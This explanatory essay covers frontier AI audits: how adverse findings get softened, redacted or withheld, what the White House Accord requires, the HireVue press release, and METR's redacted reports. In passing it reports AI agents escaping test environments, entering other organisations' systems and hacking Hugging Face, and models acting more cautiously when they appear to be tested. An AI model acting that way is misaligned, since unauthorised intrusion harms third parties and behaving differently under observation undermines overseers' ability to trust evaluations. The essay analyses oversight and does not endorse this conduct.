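# Why AI auditors may withhold adverse findings, and the disclosure rules meant to prevent it

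## Who audits AI models and how a finding reaches the public

In an AI audit, an outside organisation, the auditor, assesses a developer's AI models or safety practices. Developers are the companies that build the models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Auditors that mainly test models are called evaluators. Some evaluators, called embedded evaluators, now send staff to work inside a developer's offices, ideally with the same access as employees.

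An adverse finding is a result that shows a model or a safety practice to be worse than the developer says or than some standard requires. For example, an evaluator might get a model to help with a cyberattack after the developer promised it would refuse, or discover that a security team has been skipping checks that the company's own policy requires. The developer usually chooses the auditor, often pays it, and always controls what it can see, which gives the auditor reasons to keep such results quiet. In late 2026, six US companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, which made it more pressing to know whether auditors act on those reasons and which rules could stop them.

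*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers cannot earn trust just by publishing more, because many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes that independent experts read the confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on, much as financial auditors do. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as checking a developer's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, both with deep access to non-public information. It counts a model as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best. Several contributors to the paper work at organisations that assess models, so the call for more auditing comes partly from its likely suppliers, but the point about confidential details still holds.

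### Kinds of auditor

Developers also test their own models, and their staff know those models better than any outsider will, but the company is then judging its own work. In an audit, someone outside the company reaches the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria. An outside firm that only runs the tests its client has picked and reports the scores is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

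The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, is an outside organisation and so an auditor in the broad sense. Taxpayers fund it, so unlike a private auditor it has no fee to lose, but its staff may take what they learn to ministers or security agencies instead of the public. Like private auditors, it needs a developer's consent to see an unreleased model unless the law compels the developer to hand it over.

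Private auditors include METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research, a specialist company best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Accenture, a general consultancy, evaluates AI through its Faculty unit as one of its many lines of business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR and Accenture among the evaluators the company works with. Firms that certify companies' cybersecurity are also moving into the field.

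No standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, according to Krywko's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* In one early attempt to create a standard, a startup called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms, but developers are free to ignore it.

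### From contract to report

Suppose a developer about to release a model claims that its safeguards stop the model from helping anyone break into a company's network, but a user can get all the help he wants by splitting the request into small, innocent-looking pieces. A competent evaluator could find this hole in an afternoon, but the public might never hear of it, because someone can stop or weaken the finding at many points between signing the contract and publishing the report.

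The developer first chooses an auditor. It can pass over an organisation known for harsh reports, and nobody outside would know which candidates it had considered. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes another conflict of interest, in which the auditor helped design the controls it is now supposed to check. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this sort and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the conflict she describes is familiar from other kinds of audit.

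Next, the developer and the auditor agree on the scope of the audit, including which model to test, for which risks, and for how many weeks. If the contract covers only biological weapons, the auditor will never test the network safeguards, and the hole in them will remain. According to Desai, the auditor accepts a narrow scope, does the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Such a report can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true. The developer has more bargaining power, but the auditor also has to sign the contract and can refuse.

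The contract also settles who may publish what. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A clause agreed months before an auditor finds a problem may therefore determine whether the finding can be published.

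The evaluator then needs something to test, which only the developer can supply. Small choices about what to provide can limit what the evaluator is able to prove. If the developer provides an early version of the safeguards, it can later answer any finding by saying that the released version is different. If it provides the model but no records, the evaluator can show that a vulnerability exists but not that the company's staff already knew about it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

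An auditor's access also limits what it can honestly conclude. Brundage and colleagues grade audits using four "AI Assurance Levels". Near the bottom, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it. At level four, the highest, it could rule out any serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

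Embedding is an attempt to get further up that scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Critics expect embedding to make auditors less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among the employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

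During testing, whether a problem is found depends mostly on the evaluator, who may miss it unintentionally. The team may run out of time or lack the right specialist. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since any role without one goes unexamined. The model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing it. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. An embedded evaluator who appears to be a member of staff may therefore be testing a slightly better-behaved system than the one customers will use, though nobody seems to have measured this for embedded evaluators specifically.

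When an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, the finding can be softened as it is written up, before the developer sees it. "Splitting the request defeats the safeguard almost every time" can become "some weaknesses remain under adversarial conditions." At this stage, only the evaluator's own staff and managers can make that change, perhaps with next year's contract in mind. It leaves hardly any trace because the harsher version existed only in a draft.

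The developer reads the draft before publication, which is reasonable because auditors make mistakes and some details should stay secret. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, as long as this does not become influence over the conclusions. Secrecy matters because a report that printed the exact method of splitting the request would help attackers. A right to check a report and remove specified secrets is a confidentiality review, while a right to approve, alter or block the report is editorial control. In the imagined case, a confidentiality review would remove the method but leave in the finding that the safeguard fails, whereas editorial control could allow the developer to remove both.

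Even a right to redact only non-public information can remove much of the evidence from a report. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help rival developers. Nothing in this suggests that Anthropic buried bad news, and readers know that material is missing and roughly where. But they cannot check METR's reasoning, so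 they have to trust its conclusions.

The last step is the report, where a finding can still be shortened or kept from the public. The auditor may publish it under its own name, the developer may reduce it to a paragraph in its own document about the model, or it may go only to the company's directors. Brundage and colleagues accept that different readers should get different versions, with the full text for boards and executives (and sometimes regulators) and a summary or redacted copy for everybody else. Timing also matters a lot, because a warning about the network safeguards is most useful before release, when the developer can still fix the flaw or hold the model back, and much less useful three months later.

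If no finding appears, outsiders learn almost nothing from its absence. The safeguards may have been sound or out of scope, or a bad result may have been left out at some stage before publication. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether negative findings were softened or withheld.

### The White House Accord

At the start of 2026 most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. Two events in September changed the prospects for deeper audits. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly, and proposed embedded evaluators so that outsiders could verify that they had. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.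 "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four commitments in the two-page accord. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and behavior. An internal team should check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

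Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each disclosed incidents in which their models got out of their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. For all of these incidents, the public relied on the developer's own account.

The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories took a similar position in the text, writing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Desai objects that the accord requires independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both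 honor the accord with audits of very different quality.

The dates came later, after the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026 and the White House announced what they had agreed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor to "monitor model safety". By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It is a little odd that the auditor is due a month before the standards. The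 companies also set those standards themselves, so if a developer sets them low, its auditor will have less to find.

Under the accord's four commitments, as Mascellino and Deutscher describe them, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the board, with no mention of anyone outside the company. The December commitments that Reuters and Stan list don't include a duty to publish either. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic, but under terms the two organisations agreed between themselves. Another signatory could hire an auditor in December, receive a damning report in the spring, pass it to the board committee and begin repairs, and it would keep every one of these promises without telling the public anything.

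## What counts as withholding a finding

Withholding means keeping an adverse finding, or its seriousness, from people who would act on it, without a reason that protects others from harm. Auditors and developers can both do this without lying. An auditor who thinks a flaw is grave but reports it as trivial has withheld its seriousness. The people who would act on a finding include the developer, who can fix the flaw, as well as regulators, customers choosing a product and anyone the flaw exposes to attack. Telling one of them does not excuse withholding the finding from the others.

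The last part of the definition needs a limit, because disclosing an adverse finding nearly always harms somebody, if only the company's shareholders. Harm excuses silence only if it would come from releasing a particular detail, such as the method of an attack. Harm from people learning that the product is unsafe doesn't count, because a developer could then justify withholding any adverse finding by pointing to lost sales.

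### Forms of withholding

The plainest way to withhold a finding is never to publish it. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), an article about firms that check decision-making software for bias, reported that nondisclosure agreements almost always covered the firms' audit reports, so not publishing was normal in that trade.

A report can also be complete but come out after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it. Redaction usually leaves a visible gap, but softened wording does not. Softening is also hard to judge, because editors often tone down a first draft that did overstate its case. It becomes withholding when a reader of the final version would think the problem is smaller than the auditor does.

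Telling only the developer is often right for the first few weeks, and a private report does no harm if there is also a public one. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026, METR wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and then a public report on all four. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. If METR had stopped at the private reports, only METR and each company would have known about that company's risks.

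Two other forms leave no finding to withhold. A developer can set the scope of an audit so that it misses the problem, or choose not to look at all. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the audit consultancy ORCAA, told The Markup that companies' lawyers turn her down because discovering a problem they could not fix would take away their "plausible deniability". She called this the most common reason she doesn't get a job. O'Neil is describing customers she lost, so she is hardly neutral, but the lawyers had little apparent reason to make up such an unflattering explanation. Both forms count as withholding when someone had grounds to expect the problem and arranged for nobody to find it, which outsiders can seldom prove.

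A narrow scope does not count as withholding a finding if the auditor declares it. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to become dangerous. METR called the scope "intentionally narrow" and disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of METR's post. These disclosures let readers see how little a clean result would prove. An auditor can also make it harder for a client to steer the work. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes an audit of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, by researchers at Northeastern University. The researchers did not tell the company what the examination would involve, and they randomly picked some of the seven models they examined.

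### When the client writes the summary

Sometimes an auditor reports all its findings to the client, but the client publicizes only the favorable ones. HireVue sells software that scores job candidates' recorded interviews, and its customers have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. After critics accused its algorithms of bias, HireVue hired ORCAA to conduct an audit. In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers.

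ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA also disclosed that the audit was not comprehensive, that it did not cover the assessments HireVue builds for individual clients, and that the case it examined was not necessarily representative of the business. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about which fixes were finished.

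ORCAA also listed concerns. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score, usually because they contained too little speech. This rate differed between ethnic groups until HireVue changed the process. HireVue had not yet studied regional accents among English speakers. HireVue's past data also suggested that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment halfway.

In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable sentence, mentioned none of these concerns and called the audited case "representative". It also changed ORCAA's phrase "The assessments", which meant the ready-made ones, to "[HireVue] assessments", so the sentence reads as if it applied to everything the company sells.

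HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because it had made the full report public and had specified in the press release which scenario ORCAA audited. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that HireVue had been open to a broader audit but ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case. She added that the case they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. O'Neil said she could not comment. Brookings states that HireVue misrepresented the audit and put it behind a nondisclosure agreement. If that agreement is why O'Neil could not comment, it prevented the person best placed to correct the press release from doing so.

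This was a mild case of withholding. ORCAA itself had warned readers not to treat its areas of concern as looming risks, and anyone who followed the link could read those concerns. But a customer who read only the announcement would have believed that an outside expert had cleared far more than the audit covered.

### Good reasons for silence

Withholding some information can protect people. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for what it calls "selective disclosure". The institute would maximise transparency by default. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to publish the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*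 (2026), from the institute's British counterpart, AISI, fairly describes the post as a case for maximum transparency.

The Canadian institute would hold back three kinds of material. The first is test sets with questions and answers about building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. For these, it suggests publishing how the evaluator built and checked the set, perhaps with made-up examples. The second is records of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which would show the public how to repeat the attacks. The third is ordinary test questions, which can leak into the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

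Nearly all of this concerns how the evaluator ran the test, and none of it requires hiding that the model failed. The institute also separates three audiences. Developers may need a vulnerability in full, governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get enough to understand the result but not enough to misuse it. The post assumes that the evaluator decides what to hold back, but contracts often don't work that way.

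An unpatched security flaw justifies a delay, because attackers could use the report to exploit it. The evaluator tells the developer first and publishes once the flaw is fixed. Agreeing on a date after which the evaluator will publish anyway helps prevent a slow repair from delaying publication indefinitely. Personal data is easier to handle. The auditor of a hiring tool may watch hundreds of candidates' interviews, but it can publish rejection rates by group without identifying anyone.

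Trade secrets are a harder case, and they are not on the Canadian list. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about reviewers exposing theirs. A training method that took years to develop is a real trade secret, and a rival who read about it could copy it, but the fact that a model helps attackers is not one, even if the developer wants to keep it quiet. The distinction is harder to draw when the finding itself is commercially valuable. For example, the figures in METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research could matter both to a regulator worried about the pace and to a competitor planning its budget.

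Finally, a result may be too weak to support a claim. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on similar sets of questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better. Likewise, if a developer's safeguards score 87 in the spring and 83 in the autumn, evaluators who report a decline may be reporting noise. They can publish both scores with their intervals, say that the question is still open or, in a formal audit, decline to give an opinion. If they say nothing, readers may assume that they looked and found no problem.

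### Telling the two apart

A workable test is whether the reader still learns that the problem exists, how serious it is, and that someone removed something. In the earlier example of network safeguards that a user could defeat by splitting his request, a report passes if it states that the attack worked in 46 of 50 attempts and that the evaluator has left out the exact method. If the report replaces those figures with a sentence about "opportunities to strengthen the safeguards", it fails because the reader can't tell how serious the problem is. If it also doesn't disclose the replacement, it fails because the reader doesn't learn that anything was removed. HireVue's press release fails on its own, although ORCAA's report passes.

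When an audit's scope is narrow, nobody has removed anything, so the last question has to change. The reader should learn what the auditor did not examine and who decided that.

This test is hard to apply in practice because readers cannot judge the importance of a passage they have never seen. Someone who has read the full version must vouch for the cuts. METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. It compared the public text with what Anthropic had removed and found the redactions accurately marked and, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic gave in public. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, also vouched for the cuts to METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 when a reader asked about them. He wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report,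 and that none of these cuts had affected the conclusions. A list like that is better than a bare assurance because readers can at least consider whether items of that kind could matter.

### A hard case: the Hugging Face report

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved while hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

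Two METR staff members and one from Redwood did the work at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but hosted three, totaling six days. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning, and asked for more. After the second visit they had about 285, and they warned in their draft that these probably held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back to work on a fuller set.

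The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries of messages and files that the agents had exchanged, which they estimated covered a bit over 90% of the relevant message activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI supplied another thousand records after a complaint that some were missing, which suggests it was not trying to hide the story. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. They also had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

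The investigation's scope was more restricted than its access. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. The investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, how far the security breach extended, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. It also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

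OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, covers more of what happened, but METR and Redwood did not see it beforehand or check its claims. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the technical report left out the specific prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

OpenAI called the METR and Redwood document an independent report, but the analysis was more independent than the text. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the outline of the scope and terms, and it sent back comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. The private version had quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim quotations, so METR and Redwood paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained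 and used the main model, and some technical details and counts. Notes in the text mark these cuts.

The first page includes a statement that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful because the authors had to agree with OpenAI on the wording of each notice about a cut. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it, they could have signalled that on the first page.

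The redactions pass the test because readers can still learn clearly that the incident happened and what the agents did within the period, and can see where material is missing. It is less clear how serious the incident was, because readers can't learn from the report whether the same thing had happened elsewhere or how deep the breach went. They do learn that nobody asked the investigators to find out.

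Edits other than redactions are harder to judge. METR acknowledged changing structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, it added that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims. Few auditors disclose this much, and the admission is a reason to believe the rest of what METR says. However, some sentences may be gentler than they would have been without this concern, and readers cannot tell which ones because the earlier drafts are private.

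## Why payment and access can make an auditor keep quiet

Auditors do not have to be corrupt to withhold findings. The usual argument for expecting it assumes only that they respond to incentives, as most organisations do. It has four premises:

1. The auditor needs future fees or future access.
2. The developer decides whether the auditor gets them.
3. Publishing an adverse finding lowers the auditor's chance of getting them.
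4. Outsiders seldom learn that an auditor kept quiet, so they rarely punish it.

If all four premises hold, auditors often benefit from keeping quiet, and some will probably do so, perhaps telling themselves that the finding was too weak to publish. But each premise applies more to some auditors than to others.

### What auditors need

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many organisations that assess AI are small, so they can easily come to depend on money from the companies whose products they assess. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and traces who ran them and who funds the evaluators. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The few outside evaluators it identifies tend to work for several developers, and some take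 money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The paper relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some payments.

A fee that does not depend on the result only partly removes an auditor's financial incentive to withhold adverse findings. If the developer pays $2 million whatever the report says, the auditor earns nothing extra this year from a favorable report. But the auditor knows the developer can hire someone else next year.

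Non-profits can avoid fees. METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, so no developer could bankrupt it by cancelling a contract. It still relies on developers for access to their models and for tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. This is access dependence, an auditor's need for the developer's continuing permission to see models, staff or records, whether or not money changes hands. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay, argues that METR's financial independence "shifted the problem rather than solving it", because developers give METR access voluntarily and could stop. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. But an embedded evaluator who uses the company's equipment, with its permission, does depend on it operationally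 in the ordinary sense.

Donors presumably fund METR to examine frontier models up close, so donations would probably shrink if developers shut it out.

Donors can have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to the AI industry. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's forum, argues that organisations funded by wealth from Anthropic gradually lose the ability to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if everyone involved is honest. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, led an early investment round in Anthropic. SaferAI has ranked Anthropic first among the companies it rates, but it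 has also lowered Anthropic's score three times.

An auditor that sells other services to a developer has more to lose than the audit fee. On the web page for *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research invites readers to try its product Watcher. If a developer under assessment bought Watcher, Apollo would have those sales at stake too. For a large consultancy like Accenture, an audit could be a small part of a much bigger account. Epoch AI, a research group that also tests models, is a milder case. According to its *Support us*, Epoch charges partners at least what industry consultants would and keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. These stocks are part of a diversified portfolio, so one bad report about one developer would hardly affect them. Epoch also promises to disclose any research sponsorship from industry.

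### How far developers decide

Developers currently choose who examines them, and experts told Reuters that this raised concerns about evaluators' independence (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Developers also decide how much to show evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible and notes that OpenAI signed voluntarily, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Developers can use this discretion to reward or punish evaluators.

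One precaution under discussion could make evaluators more dependent on the companies that host them. To protect their secrets, the companies may stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. If the restriction applied to whole organisations and not only to individuals, each organisation could have only one host at a time, and losing that host would end all its embedded work. Brundage and colleagues also hope that auditors who work with several companies can spot patterns across them, and the restriction would give up that benefit.

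Developers may still choose their own auditors under regulation. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* examines state schemes in which AI developers would typically select and pay the private bodies that certify them, called independent verification organisations. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five such bodies, but a developer can still pick the most lenient of those approved.

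Developers can choose a lenient auditor without threatening anyone. Suppose three of five auditors are strict and two are lenient, by temperament. If developers mostly hire the lenient ones, the strict ones will run out of work, and after a few years only lenient auditors will remain, even though none of them changed a report under pressure. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, expect AI companies to pay more to auditors who they believe will evaluate them favourably, but add that some may pay extra for prestige.

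Developers' power over auditors has some limits. The White House accord has increased demand for auditors, and few organisations have the skills, so a good evaluator that lost one developer as a client could probably find another. But the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so a developer could also replace a demanding specialist with a less demanding firm.

### Whether criticism costs an auditor its access

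METR's dealings with Anthropic are evidence against the premise that auditors lose access when they criticise a company. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI automating AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and gave little information about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. METR then criticised the company again in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

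This record does not settle the question. When Anthropic widened METR's access, it had just promised the public stronger outside assessment, so dropping a well-known critic would have looked bad. METR also agreed with Anthropic in November that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done if METR had concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. The record is also subject to selection bias, because an auditor that a developer quietly dropped would have no later report to include.

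Developers often want to hear bad news, as long as they hear it privately. Brundage and colleagues mention that the British and American government institutes found safety issues in models before release, which developers then addressed. An auditor can therefore improve its standing with a developer by reporting a flaw privately, and damage that standing by publishing the same flaw.

The auditor's decision depends on how it expects the developer to react, and it may expect a worse reaction than it would get. This worry affected METR's Hugging Face report, even though METR had been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly three months earlier. METR feared for outside investigations in general as well as its own access, so an auditor may hold back partly to protect its whole field.

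No public figures seem to exist for how much access an AI auditor loses because of an adverse finding. Measurements of auditors' incentives have to come from other trades, for instance from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### How silence escapes notice

A withheld finding can come out if a staff member leaks it, another auditor finds the same flaw, or investigators trace an accident to that flaw. But the auditor can then plausibly claim to have missed the flaw, since auditors do miss things. Someone would need the auditor's notes or an early draft of its report to prove otherwise.

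This excuse is especially hard to disprove when the risk is that people lose control of AI systems. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. If experts can't agree on what a competent audit would have found, they can hardly show that an auditor must have found more than it published.

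### A worked example

Suppose that an auditor has found a serious flaw and is deciding whether to publish it. Let V be the value of its future work with the developer, and d the fall in its chance of keeping that work if it publishes. Publishing then costs d × V on average. Let q be the chance that someone exposes the auditor's silence, and L the auditor's loss if that happens. Silence costs q × L on average. Leaving out anything the auditor's reputation might gain from publishing, the auditor does better to publish if

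q × L > d × V

Suppose, using invented numbers, that future work is worth $10 million to the auditor and that publishing lowers the chance of keeping it from 90% to 50%, so d is 0.4. Suppose also that exposure would cost the auditor $20 million and has a 10% chance of happening. Staying silent then saves an expected $4 million in future work, against an expected loss of $2 million from exposure. The auditor is better off financially staying silent, even though exposure would cost twice as much as all the future work is worth.

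Publishing costs the auditor less than withholding once q passes 0.2, because the expected cost of withholding then exceeds 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million, which is the cost of publishing. Publishing also costs less if q stays at 0.1 and d falls to 0.1, since it would then cost $1 million, compared with $2 million for withholding. Raising L alone is harder, because it would have to pass $40 million and a small auditor may not have that much to lose.

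A long contract reduces V. If the $10 million covers five years of work at $2 million a year, and the developer cannot cancel the first three, only $4 million is at stake. Publishing then costs $1.6 million and is the better choice. The pressure to keep quiet returns as the renewal gets closer.

The risk of a lawsuit raises the expected cost of publishing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, although it let METR publish without redactions. An auditor that published despite such a veto would presumably breach its contract. A 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $10 million would raise the cost of publishing in the example to $4.5 million, and publishing would be the better choice only if q exceeded 0.225. This expected cost understates the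 deterrent, because a small organisation might not survive losing. Keeping quiet also carries legal risk, for example if a customer relies on a clean report and suffers a loss, but only if someone discovers that the auditor withheld findings.

Auditors can also soften a finding instead of hiding it. Suppose that softer wording lowers d to 0.1, and lowers q to 0.02 because it is hard to prove that a sentence should have been harsher. The softened report then costs the auditor $1 million in lost work and $0.4 million in risk of exposure, and the $1.4 million total is less than the cost of either silence or a frank report. If these assumptions are roughly right, softened reports should be more common than withheld ones.

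The formula also treats the auditor as purely selfish. Many evaluators presumably took the job because they worry about AI, and they would hate to hide a danger. But the same worry can lead them to keep quiet, because someone who expects next year's models to be far more dangerous might let a moderate problem pass now to keep the access needed to audit those models.

An individual staff member's incentives can differ from the auditing organization's. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, linking to METR's own disclosures, that the team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic included someone who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He offers no evidence that this affected the assessment. But a person in that position stands to gain a new salary and perhaps shares, while their old employer would bear most of the damage if anyone later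 exposed a withheld finding.

Other ties could make an auditor harsher. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, an adverse finding about OpenAI could please one of Goodfire's investors.

### The auditor's reputation

The best objection to this argument is that an auditor's main asset is its reputation. A developer hires outsiders so that customers, investors and the public will believe the result, and a report from a firm known for withholding bad results won't convince them. An auditor caught withholding once could lose all its clients, so L is very large. The example also left out the new work that a frank report may bring in. If that work brought in more than $2 million, publishing would be the better choice even with q at 0.1.

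METR's experience fits this view. Its criticism of Anthropic probably helps explain why people trust it, and perhaps why Anthropic wanted it inside the company. Bova et al. add that a company may struggle to win users' trust if a rival can show that it had a more relevant and reliable evaluation.

However, concern for its reputation deters an auditor from withholding a finding only if people could discover the omission. An auditor that publishes nine adverse findings and withholds the tenth and worst looks as candid as one that had only nine to publish. Even a large L has little effect when exposure is very unlikely. With q at 0.01, L would have to exceed $400 million before the auditor in the example preferred to publish.

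Even a published judgment can be hard to check. METR wrote in its November assessment that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had multiple plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. An auditor with evidence like this could choose the gentlest interpretation without lying, and readers would have no way to tell. Nothing suggests that METR did so.

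The effect of an auditor's reputation also depends on who is judging it. The public may value frankness, but the developer signs the contract and may prefer an auditor known for discretion. Credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and Bova et al. cite the agencies' position before the 2007–8 financial crisis as an example of how new risks can go largely unnoticed.

Reputation works best to keep auditors honest when outsiders can repeat their tests. After a model's release, anyone can try to get past its safeguards, so an auditor that wrongly called them sound would soon lose credibility. But outsiders cannot repeat the work of embedded evaluators, who examine a developer's internal records or unreleased models.

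### Paying auditors to be vigilant

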